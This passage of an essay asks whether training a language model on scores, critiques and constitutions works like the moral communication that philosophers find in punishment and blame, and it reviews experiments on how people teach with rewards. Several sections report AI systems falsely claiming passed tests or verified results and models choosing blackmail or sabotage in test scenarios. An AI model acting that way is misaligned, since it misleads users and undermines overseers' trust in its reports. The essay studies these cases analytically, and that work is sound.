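# Does training on blame and correction work like moral communication to a language model?

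## Correcting a language model and blaming a person

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat and coding assistants run on such models, and the companies that build them shape their behavior through training. People also shape one another's behavior, often through blame and punishment, which some philosophers consider forms of communication. On this view, a person who blames a colleague tells her that she did wrong and why, and wants her to act differently because she has understood. Whether a developer does anything similar when correcting a model depends partly on what counts as communication and partly on how training works.

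Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug in a payroll program and then run the program's tests, which are short checks that the code still does what it should. The assistant edits the code, never runs the tests, and replies that all 48 pass.

Assistants also misreport their work in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a model release in July, describes a case inside the company. The model GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. The script had just assigned the expected answer. OpenAI bases its judgments about what a model knew on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions, with another language model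 as judge, and found severe overselling of results in 1.8% of them. In one session, the assistant asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool, got sixteen empty replies, and then wrote up a list of decisions that the user had never made.

On coding tasks that OpenAI (2026) chose because they tend to lead models to misreport, GPT-6 Astra made misleading statements a quarter as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

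### Five ways to correct the false report

A developer who wants fewer such replies can choose from at least five kinds of correction, which differ in how much of the reason for the correction they can convey to the model.

The simplest correction is a low score. A grader, human or automatic, reads the reply about the 48 tests and gives it 0.1 out of 1. This is a scalar reward, a single number that comes without a reason. A rude reply or a fix that broke the program might have earned the same 0.1. The score also depends on what the grader can see. Someone who reads the final message but not the log of commands may well give the false report 0.9. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes false appearances of success mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training.

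A grader can also compare the false report with a second reply, which admits that the code has changed but the tests have not run, and mark the second reply as better. Since the two replies have much in common, the comparison narrows down the possible reasons for the correction. It doesn't settle whether the grader preferred the honest reply because it was honest or because it was shorter.

Alternatively, the developer can write a good reply and train the model to reproduce it. The reply always shows what to do, but it shows why only if the writer includes the reason. The writer could stop at "I have not run the tests", or could also explain that the user is about to release the program and needs to know.

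A written critique explains what is wrong with a reply. It might explain that no command in the log produced the claimed result, and that people will be paid the wrong amount if the user relies on it. A revised reply follows. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model writes such critiques and revisions of its own answers, guided by a list of written principles (TDWI, 2026). The developer's choice of which of these texts to train on matters a lot. If the developer keeps only the revision, the training data contains just the improved answer, however good the reasons in the critique were.

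The last kind of correction trains the model on documents about why honest reporting matters, rather than on the particular reply. These might include an article about a bridge inspection that nobody carried out, or a story in which an AI admits to an unfinished job. The best-known document of this kind is *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave. Askell and Carlsmith address it to Claude as its main reader, explain most of its rules, and want Claude to "understand and ideally agree" with the reasoning. They think unexplained rules tend to generalize worse than judgment combined with a few rules that the model understands well. For example, a model that learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this did the user no good, might also learn the broader and worse lesson that it is the kind of assistant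 that protects itself first.

### Weights and the stages of training

Whatever a language model keeps from any of the five corrections is in its weights. These are the numbers it uses to compute how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. A large model has many billions of weights, and no single one stands for "report test results honestly". Training makes many small changes to the weights, each of which makes some continuations more probable and others less so. A formula called a loss function determines the direction of these changes. When training stops, the weights stay as they are.

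When a user scolds the assistant in a chat, the model's weights do not change. The scolding becomes part of the text that the model continues. It may well improve the rest of that conversation, but it has no effect on later ones unless the product stores it or the developer trains on it. So the correction that looks most like blame, a rebuke from someone the false report has let down, normally does not change the model lastingly. The corrections that do are made in training, outside any conversation with the person affected.

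Developers train language models in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses by far the most text. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. People often blame each other, make excuses and apologize in these texts. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* points out that a model that predicts such text well will produce output shaped by the evaluations in the text, "whether or not it takes any stance toward it". After pretraining alone, a model can presumably write a convincing scene in which an engineer gets caught faking a test result, but this doesn't guarantee that it will report its own results honestly.

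Midtraining continues the same training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as training on documents that contain facts, rules or motivations meant to influence the model's later behavior. The documents look like ordinary pretraining text, with no user or assistant. Developers often have another model write them, a practice called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes SDF and alignment midtraining as mechanically equivalent. The articles and stories about honest reporting would be used at this stage.

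In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token, mostly in conversations with a user. Developers usually use this stage to train on model answers and on answers revised after a critique.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model that developers fit to human preferences between answers, so the preferred answers influence the model through a numerical score. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer.

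The order can vary, and developers mix the methods. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used both a large set of worked examples showing how its written principles apply and penalties for cheating and unauthorized actions.

The developer wants the model to have a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. An assistant that has stopped inventing test results for payroll programs, but makes up a temperature reading in a chemistry report, does not have the disposition to report honestly. Out-of-distribution generalization is how a model behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on, and it matters because nobody can put every situation into the training data. Baines and colleagues add a less obvious difficulty, which is that even in the situations the data does cover, it may not establish why the right answer is right. Suppose that every grader in training could read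 the log of commands. Then a model that never claims a result it lacks would get the same scores as a model that avoids such claims only when someone can check. The two would behave differently only after release, with a user who doesn't look at logs.

A stated reason could help here, at least in principle. "The user will rely on this" applies just as well when nobody is checking.

### The conceptual question and the causal question

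Suppose a human engineer had sent the false report about the 48 tests. Her manager could cut her bonus without a word. That would resemble a parking ticket, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) gives as an example of a mere penalty, one that puts a cost on an act but need not condemn it. Or the manager could tell her that she claimed a result she did not have and that a colleague trusted it. She could then explain that she ran the tests on another machine, or admit that she has no excuse and apologize. Joel Feinberg and Antony Duff are the philosophers most closely associated with the idea that punishment expresses or communicates condemnation in this way.

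The conceptual question is whether training a model meets the conditions for moral communication of this kind. One condition is uptake, which means that the addressee understands the message for what it is and changes because of its content. Another comes from an objection to communicative theories reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a practice which respects people as rational agents must leave them "free to remain unpersuaded". The same entry reports the complaint that punishment aimed at reform treats offenders as objects to be reshaped by whatever efficient technique is available.

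If models could be wronged by training, it would be easy to see why someone would make that complaint about it. A low score is at most like a cut bonus, with no reasons attached. A critique or a constitution has the form of a message with reasons, but an ordinary training step on that text changes the weights whether or not the model would have agreed with it if asked. Askell and Carlsmith partly address this worry by promising that Anthropic will explain its reasoning to Claude and try to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement. Whether a channel for disagreement outside the training step is enough depends on what exactly the conditions are.

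The causal question, whether the reasons in the training data change what the model later does, is narrower and easier to answer. A researcher could train two copies of one model on corrections that demonstrate the same conduct, include reasons in only one of the data sets, and compare the copies in situations new to both. Researchers can't answer the question from the improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI worked on Astra's behavior throughout its training and nobody has isolated the effect of reasons.

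In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a Claude model in invented scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmail or sabotage. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on replies that declined such opportunities reduced this to 15%, and training on replies that also reasoned about the ethics reduced it to about 3%. However, the researchers gave extra instructions to the model that wrote the replies with ethical reasoning, and those instructions may have changed more than the amount of reasoning. The training scenarios also closely resembled the test scenarios. The result suggests but does not establish that the ethical reasoning caused the larger drop.

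Even a well-supported yes would leave the conceptual question open, because the content of a text can change a model's behavior without persuading the model of anything. One of the instructions Kutasov and colleagues tried describes a ruthless assistant who will stop at nothing to reach its goals. They note that misbehavior falls by more when this instruction precedes *well-behaved* replies during training. Presumably the training has to counteract the instruction more strongly, and that effect remains when the instruction is removed. The instruction changed the model's behavior in the opposite direction from what it recommends, so the change wouldn't count as uptake.

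Reasons that favor the right behavior could also work without the model understanding them. They might indicate which feature of an answer matters in training, honesty rather than brevity, much as a label on a photograph indicates which object a classifier should look for. Or they might make the model more likely to write in the voice of a conscientious character. Either effect would be useful to a developer who wants true test reports, but it isn't obvious that either amounts to a wrongdoer's understanding that an act was wrong.

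The two questions are connected. If stated reasons made no difference to later behavior, there would be no uptake, since uptake requires change because of the content. There might still have been an attempt to communicate, just as a judge has still told an offender something even if the offender listens and shrugs.

### What kinds of evidence bear on them

Philosophers can work out which conditions a message of blame has to meet, and so which facts about training would be relevant, but not how a model generalizes. Experiments on people test the human half of the comparison. If people treat most punishment as a consequence to weigh against what they gain from an act, and mostly ignore its message, then a model that responds only to scores is more like them than the philosophers' accounts suggest.

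The mathematics of training shows what a score, a preference or an example can pass on to the weights in a single step. It is much less useful for predicting how a model with billions of weights will behave in a new situation after millions of steps, so researchers have to train models and test them. Some have trained models on written criticism of single answers and on documents that explain whole sets of rules. Others have used scores alone, which provides a baseline. If scores already produce broad honesty, or broad dishonesty, then reasons are not the only thing that generalizes. Experiments that first teach a model reasons and then train it in a way that conflicts with them can show how well the teaching lasts.

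Tests of whether a model acts on the reasons it states are relevant to both questions, because a model may have learned only to recite those reasons. Baines and colleagues trained two models on the same charter of rules, then gave one of them a little further training that went against the charter. Both models endorsed the charter about equally often when asked about it in conversation. But when they had to make decisions under it, one usually followed it and the other usually did not.

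## What philosophers require of punishment and blame that communicate

Joel Feinberg's distinction between penalties and punishment, from his 1965 article "The Expressive Function of Punishment", can explain how a silently cut bonus differs from a reproach. Philosophers then usually defined punishment as hard treatment that an authority imposes on someone for breaking a rule. Feinberg objected that this definition covers parking tickets as well as prison sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* lists demotions and failing grades among his other examples of penalties. Feinberg argued that punishment, unlike these penalties, expresses condemnation, which he took to be a blend of resentment and stern disapproval.

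Hard treatment is the burden imposed on someone, such as a fine or years in a cell. In real punishments, it usually accompanies condemnation. Feinberg wrote of a prisoner that "the very walls of his cell condemn him" (quoted in Primoratz 1989, *Punishment as Language*). But either can occur without the other. A court could denounce a theft in a solemn statement and send the thief home, and a city can tow a car without denouncing its owner. Feinberg thought that condemnation and hard treatment each needed a justification because each can harm the person subjected to it.

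Condemnation also does things that a penalty alone can't. Engen (2014), in *Communication, Expression, and the Justification of Punishment*, retells Feinberg's example of a Texas law under which a husband could lawfully kill a man he caught in adultery with his wife. People who wanted such killers punished may have wanted, above all, to stop the law from approving of the killings in their name, and charging the killers a fee would not have done that. Feinberg was analyzing what punishment is, and left it to others to say whether its message could justify it. Jean Hampton and Antony Duff argued that it could, because of what the message is meant to do for the offender.

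### Moral education and secular penance

In her 1984 moral education theory, Hampton compared punishment to an electrified fence. An animal that touches the fence learns to avoid it, but a person can also ask why it is there. Hampton wants the offender to conclude that the act it blocks is morally wrong. On her account, punishment helps because it interrupts the offender's pursuit of his own interests and so prompts him to think about the harm he did to his victim. Parents who punish a child have the same goal. Hampton described punishment as something done "for him, not to him" because the offender benefits if the lesson succeeds.

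The fence also shows how education differs from conditioning. Conditioning works if the offender keeps away, but moral education works only if he keeps away because he sees that the act is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the theory reply that many offenders already see this and act from impulse or weakness of will. They also doubt that a liberal state should coerce adults to improve them morally.

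Duff agrees that people who commit serious crimes typically know they are doing wrong. In his communicative theory, the state tries to persuade the offender to face up to a wrong that he may have recognized all along. If he repents, he should then reform his conduct and seek reconciliation with his victim and the community. Duff calls the sentence a "secular penance". Its burden keeps the offender's attention on the crime, and by undergoing it he makes the apology he owes.

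Duff insists that this kind of persuasion must be able to fail. Engen explains why by contrasting it with hypnosis and brainwashing, which implant a belief without leaving the person free to reject it. This freedom is limited, since an offender cannot decline the prison sentence. But he can serve all of it and come out convinced that he did nothing wrong, and on Duff's account the state has to accept that.

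It is less clear why the state needs prison to express condemnation when a formal conviction already does so. Primoratz answers that many criminals don't respond to moral language, so the state has to translate its condemnation into "the language of self-interest". But the moral message may be lost in translation. Someone who gives up burglary because he dreads another year in prison has understood the penalty, but may think about burglary just as he did before. Hegel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complained that deterrence treats "a man like a dog". Some philosophers reply that the law appeals to moral reasons first and reserves the threat for people who aren't moved by them.

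### The wrongdoer who does not listen

An offender may be unable to understand the message of his punishment, or may understand it and not care. Engen calls such an offender an unreceptive wrongdoer and thinks communicative theories cannot account for him. Most people would imprison an unrepentant murderer whether or not they expected prison to change his mind. But if the point of prison is to communicate, the state has the least reason to imprison the hardened criminals who are least likely to listen.

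Hampton and Duff both argue that an attempt at communication can be justified even if it fails. Engen replies that an attempt needs some prospect of success, just as it makes little sense to sit a bar exam in a language one cannot read. If psychologists could predict with certainty that nothing would ever move a particular murderer, punishing him could no longer be an attempt to move him, but it would seem no less justified. Duff also maintains that nobody could have morally adequate grounds for treating a person as beyond redemption. Primoratz finds this almost otherworldly and asks whether we owe such hope to Klaus Barbie, the Nazi war criminal.

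Engen and Primoratz both prefer theories that require punishment to express condemnation but not to communicate it successfully. Engen points out that a castaway who screams "Help!" on a deserted island has expressed a need even though nobody has heard it. Primoratz compares punishment to a poster on a busy street, meant for the victim and the public as well as the criminal. Punishing the criminal reaffirms the right he violated, even if he shrugs. Wringe's *Are There Expressive Constraints on Incarceration?* goes further and makes the political community the main audience, so the theory no longer has a problem with offenders who don't listen. His *Rethinking Expressive Theories of Punishment* requires little of an audience. The sender must reasonably think the recipient can understand the message, but the recipient need not accept it.

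A developer can express condemnation without communicating it to a model. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol lets the public know that the company considers it misconduct to pass off an assigned answer as a computed one, and it would do so even if no model ever read the report. Whether training communicates anything to the model is harder to answer because it depends on the model.

### Blame as address

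Most blame involves no court or sentence, so it may be a better comparison for training than punishment is. In *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, Macnamara defends an argument that began with the philosopher Gary Watson. Someone who blames addresses the wrongdoer in particular, just as a parent who tells the children to clean their room addresses them. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the room herself, the demand has failed, because the parent wanted the children to do it in response to being told. Someone who blames likewise wants a response from the wrongdoer, typically that they feel guilt and express it by apologizing and making amends.

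Only someone who can respond in this way can be the addressee of blame, so Macnamara concludes that blame presupposes moral competence. Moral competence is more than competence with reasons in general. Philosophers usually illustrate the difference with psychopaths, who they generally think reason well enough but don't appreciate the moral force of what they do to others.

T. M. Scanlon objects that people often keep their resentment to themselves, and that a private feeling is not a form of communication. Macnamara answers that a message can exist before anyone sends it, like a "No Trespassing" sign that is still in the garage. Wang argues in *The Communication Argument and the Pluralist Challenge* that blame plausibly has several aims, and that an argument from only one of them may not establish what every responsible agent must be able to do. So a being that cannot take up a reproach might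 still be a fitting target for another kind of blame, such as protest.

Fricker (2014) argues in *What's the Point of Blame?* that communicative blame aims at remorse, a pained understanding of the wrong itself, and through remorse at better conduct. Suppose your neighbors promised to walk your dog while you were away and didn't. You might get them to regret it by refusing to water their plants, but they would be sorry about the plants rather than the broken promise. Communicative blame also has to be a dialogue. The neighbors might have a good answer, and you might end up admitting that you overreacted. Fricker counts this as success too, because the two sides now understand the matter more alike.

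Remorse is harder to explain in someone who saw no reason to act differently. Fricker takes an answer from Bernard Williams, who suggested that blame can be "proleptic", meaning that it treats a person as already recognizing a reason that it helps them come to recognize. You speak to the neighbors as if they recognized that a promise to look after an animal matters. If they care at all about your respect, your reproach may unsettle them enough that they begin to recognize it.

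In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) bases her account of responsibility on this mechanism. She treats the capacity to respond to moral reasons as a skill that people develop and maintain through feedback from one another, including resentment and indignation. Telling a wrongdoer "you could have done otherwise" is partly a way to encourage him, and the encouragement helps make the statement true. On her account, an agent is responsible if it is susceptible to this kind of help, "experienced as a form of moral address", even if it wasn't responsive to the right reason when it acted. McGeer also treats answering back as legitimate. If the accused person is indignant in return, the two have to work out which of them misjudged the reasons, and either may learn from it.

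### Four tests

These philosophers disagree about prisons, audiences and guilt. But their accounts overlap enough to yield four tests of whether a correction communicates in the way that blame or punishment can:

- The message conveys what was wrong and why. A parking ticket need not do this, and neither does the shock from Hampton's fence unless the offender can work out why the fence is there.
- Someone is there who can understand the message. Engen's unreceptive wrongdoer is a problem for communicative theories because he may fail this test.
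- The change comes through that understanding. Neighbors who walk the dog next time for the sake of their plants have changed for another reason.
- The addressee can question the message or refuse it. Duff's prisoner can do so from his cell, and Fricker and McGeer both expect it in ordinary blame.

Much human punishment would fail at least one of these requirements. How people actually interpret and use punishment is an empirical question, and a model's training should not have to meet a standard that human practice rarely meets.

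### Applying the tests to a model

A score of 0.1 for the false report about the 48 tests fails the first test. The score resembles what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called dispraise, which he compared to grading apples at a supermarket, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in discussing blame. Shoppers who judge one apple worse than another do not hold the apple responsible for anything, and a grader who marks one of two replies as better is doing the same kind of grading. Critiques and explanatory documents easily pass the first test, as does a model answer that includes the reason.

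Not all training texts address the model, however. A training article about an uninspected bridge addresses nobody in particular, and a model that learns from it is like a passerby who reads Primoratz's poster. Askell and Carlsmith, by contrast, wrote Claude's constitution to Claude. In Constitutional AI, the model writes a critique of its own answer, which looks a little like self-blame. Fricker considers self-blame part of remorse, but in her account it results from a reproach by someone the wrongdoer has hurt, and no user takes part in the critique.

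#### Whether anyone is there to understand

A current model can explain why it is wrong to invent test results, including how the user will rely on them and who may be paid the wrong amount. If understanding a message is the ability to work out its content and implications, such a model arguably understands. That would probably meet the low standard in *Rethinking Expressive Theories of Punishment*.

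Macnamara's standard is much harder to meet because it includes the capacity to feel guilt. A model can write an apology, but a system with no feelings could have learned to do so from its pretraining text, so the apology is weak evidence of guilt. Nobody has a test that would settle whether a model can feel guilt. For now, the safest comparison is with an agent who has rational competence and whose moral competence is unknown. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent with only rational competence can be morally responsible.

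A developer who trains a model on a letter to "Claude" during midtraining is writing to a character that later stages of training have yet to establish. On most accounts of address, this is a defect. It is less of a defect on a proleptic account, where addressing someone can help them become someone who can be addressed.

#### Whether the change comes through understanding

When a developer shows a model a critique and asks for a revision, the content of the critique affects the new reply. A critique of rudeness alone might have produced a more polite report that was still false. This step looks more like change because of content than anything else in training does, at least if the model is responding to the reason given and not just to a cue such as the word "log".

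The model's weights, however, change only when the developer trains on the revision, and training would work the same way on a revision that added a second false claim. When an engineer takes a reproach to heart, the understanding that made her sorry also guides her later work. In a model, any understanding it had occurred while it read the critique, and a separate procedure produced the lasting change. When the model is trained on a score, understanding and lasting change are even less connected, because the model does not normally read its score.

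This doesn't rule out uptake altogether. Training on text that includes the reasons might dispose the model to respond to those reasons wherever they apply. It would then act well for the right reason, even though persuasion didn't produce the disposition. Upbringing sometimes shapes people in the same way.

#### Whether the model can refuse

Suppose the payroll project runs its tests automatically whenever someone saves a file, all 48 tests really had passed, and the grader's log was incomplete. A human engineer would point this out, and her manager would withdraw the accusation. A model that gets a score of 0.1 has no chance to point it out, and the update goes ahead.

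When an update fails to have its intended effect, the model has not refused it. Developers could make some room for objections by showing the model the critique, letting it reply, and dropping the correction if the reply is convincing. This would be an improvement by the standards of McGeer and Fricker, and it might also catch graders' mistakes. But the model still could not refuse the update itself. If the developer finds the objection unconvincing, training continues and, if successful, removes the disposition that led the model to object.

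Training differs from the punishment of Duff's prisoner because the state imposes a burden on him but leaves him to decide whether to change his mind, while a developer imposes the change itself. Under Engen's distinction between rational communication and implanted belief, a weight update counts as implanting belief, however good the reasons in the training text are. It also resembles conditioning in that it works whether or not the subject understands the point.

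### The case for treating a model as an addressee

The contrast depends on a somewhat idealized picture of human blame. Fricker calls blame "a technique of control", and the proleptic mechanism works by exploiting a person's wish for respect to move them toward a reason they did not accept. Parents reproach small children who cannot yet evaluate or refuse the reproach. If people become able to respond to moral reasons partly through pressure they had no chance to assess, a developer might say that training does the same for a model. A constitution written to Claude as if it were already honest, and used to train it to be honest, would be an unusually effective proleptic message.

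This argument is most likely to succeed on McGeer's account, because that account requires so little of the agent beforehand. But it still requires the agent to experience the feedback as moral address, and McGeer suspects that this depends largely on typical human emotional sensitivities. Without that condition, almost anything that responds to shaping would qualify, including a potter's clay. The proleptic view also assumes that the agent will later be able to answer for itself. A child whose parents blamed her too early can tell them so at fifteen. The equivalent for a model would be that its considered objections could later change how its developer trains it. Anthropic's promise to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement is a step toward this, although how big a step depends on what happens to the objections.

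A different argument starts from blameworthiness. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) imagine two taxi drivers, a human named Travis and a self-driving car named Tesber, each of whom cares only about profit. Each finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night, works out that nobody is watching, and runs him over to save time. Travis is clearly to blame because his action expresses indifference to moral considerations, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that the same is true of Tesber.

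Altehenger and colleagues' argument works only if Tesber has desires but lacks the right ones. They adopt a theory on which an agent cares about something if it desires that thing for its own sake, and then consider the main accounts of desire. On one account, to desire something is to tend to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber tends to do what it believes will bring profit. On another, the reward theory, a desire is a feature of a learning system. A dancer desires his partner's smiles if seeing her smile makes his brain strengthen whatever he just did, and Tesber learns from profit in much the same way. Whether Tesber has desires is doubtful only on an account that requires feelings, and even there they regard the question as open.

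It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. In RLHF, a separate reward model produces the score, so it is debatable whether the learning system is the language model or the whole training apparatus. The account of desires as tendencies fits a released model better, because a released model is no longer learning. An assistant that reliably makes its work look finished, whether or not it is, might count as desiring to look successful and lacking a desire to be honest.

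If all of this is right, a model would be blameworthy in the sense that philosophers call attributability, which means that its conduct reflects on it in a way that warrants a negative judgment. It would not follow that the model can take part in a conversation about that judgment. Altehenger and colleagues accept that AI systems may be unable to join a normative conversation or feel sorry, and that blaming them would then not serve what Fricker regards as the main purpose of blame. They argue that people can still use blame to protest what a system did, signal commitment to the norm it broke, or start a discussion among those who hear of it. In a companion paper, Altehenger and Menges (2024) conclude that these functions give us some reason to extend blame to AI. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, thinks the practice is dangerous because it helps the companies that build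 the systems dodge responsibility. Altehenger and colleagues allow that Tesber's designers may be to blame as well, which narrows the disagreement.

People can use blame for protest, signaling and public discussion without the wrongdoer's cooperation. So the argument from blameworthiness supports condemning what a model did, but does little to show that training communicates with the model. The proleptic argument is a more promising way to show that, but it depends on a capacity to answer back that present training mostly doesn't use.

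### Whether training contains hard treatment

Punishment, unlike blame, requires a burden, and most philosophers add that whoever imposes the burden must intend it as one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by comparing punishment with taxes. People find taxes burdensome, but a state would willingly raise the money without burdening anyone if it could. A punishment that did not burden the offender would fail to serve its purpose.

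The low score is the obvious candidate for a burden in training. Calling it a burden assumes that something goes worse for the model when it gets a low score. This may be true in a thin sense even if models do not suffer. If the reward theory of desire is correct and applies to a language model in training, the model might want high scores, and a low score would frustrate that want. But the developer's intention is still like the tax collector's, because a developer who could get honest test reports without giving any low scores would lose nothing.

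Even a real burden of this kind would not do what Hampton and Duff want hard treatment to do. If prison changes a prisoner for the better, it does so through his experience of it, by interrupting his plans and giving him time to think about his crime. The training program converts a low score into small changes to the model's weights without needing the model to experience the score, and the model has no time afterward to think about its false report.

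Weight updates in training share one function of hard treatment. Primoratz wants condemnation to take the form of punishment because many criminals do not take words alone seriously. A user's rebuke in a chat has no lasting effect on a model either, so the developer has to change the weights. But prison gives the criminal a motive to take the message seriously, which he may or may not act on, while a weight update supplies no motive and directly makes the change that a motive might have led to.

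Training is not punishment by Feinberg's definition unless it imposes a burden that the developer intends as a burden. Fricker's *Minimalist Blame* (2025) would suggest that the comparison with blame does not depend on such a burden. On her current view, communicative blame imposes no harm and aims only at remorse. Remorse may hurt a great deal, but it comes from seeing the truth about one's own conduct, which cannot be a harm done by the blamer. A developer who hopes to correct a model by giving it reasons therefore doesn't need to find anything in training that hurts.

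## Experiments on how people use and read punishment

A dog owner who trains with shocks and biscuits may be relying on the same mechanism as Hampton's electrified fence, or may be trying to tell the dog something. It is hard to tell which by watching, because a biscuit for the right action both rewards the dog and marks the action as right. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) described a task in which these two purposes call for different feedback. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzed the 2015 experiments and added new ones, with more than 700 participants in total.

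### Walking a virtual dog home

The task shows a dog on a square of nine tiles on a screen. The dog starts at the bottom left and should reach the house at the top right by walking up the left side and then along the top. The other four tiles are a garden it should avoid. After each step, the participant responds on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

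A reward-maximizing learner treats this feedback as something to collect. It gives an action $a$ in a situation $s$ the value

$Q(s,a) = f_0 + \gamma f_1 + \gamma^2 f_2 + \dots$

Here $f_0$ is the feedback on the action itself, and the later terms are the feedback the learner expects if it then collects as much as it can. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts. The learner takes the action with the highest value.

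A signal-reading learner treats the same feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants. It considers many possible target behaviors $\pi$ and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule:

$P(\pi \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi)$

The learner assigns a higher probability to targets that better predict the praise and scolding so far. It then acts in line with the probable targets, using praise only as information.

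Suppose a teacher praises every step in the right direction and scolds every wrong one. The dog can walk up, up and right for three praises, down into the garden and down again for two scoldings, and left out of the garden, back to its start, for a fourth praise. Each lap earns it 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1. Entering the house earns one more reward but ends the day, so a reward maximizer that cares enough about later rewards will put off going in and keep walking laps. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. The signal reader goes home, because it takes the praise to mean that the steps toward the house were right.

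A teacher who thought of feedback as an incentive would have to remove the loop. She could easily do this by giving the reward only at the door, or by punishing the wrong steps severely enough to cancel the praise.

### The feedback people gave

In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues (2015), 39 people gave feedback on isolated steps by 24 different dogs. Judging by what the participants themselves said dogs like, 36 of them gave feedback that would make at least one loop rewarding for a dog to walk. Feedback on the six steps of the loop added up to +1.20 on average. The participants did not seem to think that dogs ignore later rewards, since 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Ho and colleagues reported that only one participant gave feedback in a pattern that suited a reward maximizer.

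People may use praise as a message but biscuits as a reward, and a scale that mixes them would hide the difference. Ho and colleagues therefore gave 40 people a scale with only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 a scale with only scolding and praise. In the first group 36 people created loops, and in the second 35 did.

A teacher might also begin with generous praise and plan to withdraw it later. To test this, the researchers had 37 people train a single dog that improved from day to day whatever they did. When the dog walked the lap on the last day, its total was still positive, averaging +0.67. But when another 41 people watched the dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the lap, the total was no longer reliably above zero. They had reduced their praise for correct steps but not eliminated it. This result fits the reinforcement account best, since some of these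 teachers may have been weaning the dog off its rewards.

In the last three experiments, with 180 people each, the learners were algorithms that responded to the feedback. Some maximized reward and others read the feedback as a signal. Both kinds mostly learned to stay on the path, but people were much more successful at getting the signal readers into the house. The reward maximizers tended to find the loops. Their teachers could see this but did not cut the rewards that the dogs were exploiting. In one experiment, they gave slightly *more* reward to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. A simulated teacher that rewarded only the entry into the house, and punished wrong steps, could train every one of the algorithms. People made the same mistake when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

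These results are strong evidence that people do not design feedback for a reward maximizer, but the evidence about what they do instead is less clear. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants praised right steps and punished wrong ones, but 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Neither account predicted this. Those 16 participants may have been communicating where dogs are allowed to walk, or teaching a first lesson before the full route.

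By the philosophers' standards, the message also contains little. People who use this scale to praise or scold the dog tell it whether a step was right or wrong but not why, so it never learns that anyone cares about the flowers.

### Punishments that differ in what they convey

If people use punishment to send a message, they should care less about how much it harms the recipient. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020) tested this with punishments that did the recipient no harm. For example, a software team might put a rubber chicken on the desk of whoever broke the program, which does little harm but sends a clear message. Participants expected harmless punishments that carried a message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations they preferred the harmless ones. They also expected a person to learn more from a punishment when its intent was easier to infer. The full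 report, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), concludes that people treat punishment as a signal to interpret rather than a reward to maximize.

People's expectations about effectiveness don't fully support that conclusion. Their belief that a harmless punishment would work doesn't show that it would work on the criminals Primoratz had in mind, who do not respond to words.

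Burdensome punishments can also differ in their message. Mott and Solomon (2025), in *Undoing harm*, distinguish punishments meant to undo a harmful act from punishments meant to harm the person who did it. For example, the engineer who falsely reported 48 passing tests could have to run them and correct the payroll, or she could lose her bonus. Participants thought people who received the first kind of punishment were more likely to change for the better. Duff's secular penance emphasizes making amends, so it seems closer to this kind than a plain prison term does.

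Mott and Solomon then separated the purpose of a punishment from what its recipient believed the purpose was. In their scenarios, some recipients believed that a punishment meant to hurt them was meant to undo the harm, and others made the opposite mistake. Participants' predictions followed these mistaken beliefs. What participants thought the recipient had learned statistically accounted for at least part of this effect. So ordinary people appear to hold something like the uptake condition.

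People who punish also seem to want that understanding for its own sake. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein found that people who would otherwise punish harshly accepted a milder punishment if they could tell the wrongdoer the reason for it, and that a wish to deter future wrongs did not explain this. Ho and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Funk, Gollwitzer and McGeer, in which people were satisfied after punishing someone who had wronged them only if the wrongdoer signaled that he had understood the punishment as a message.

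### Reading the punisher

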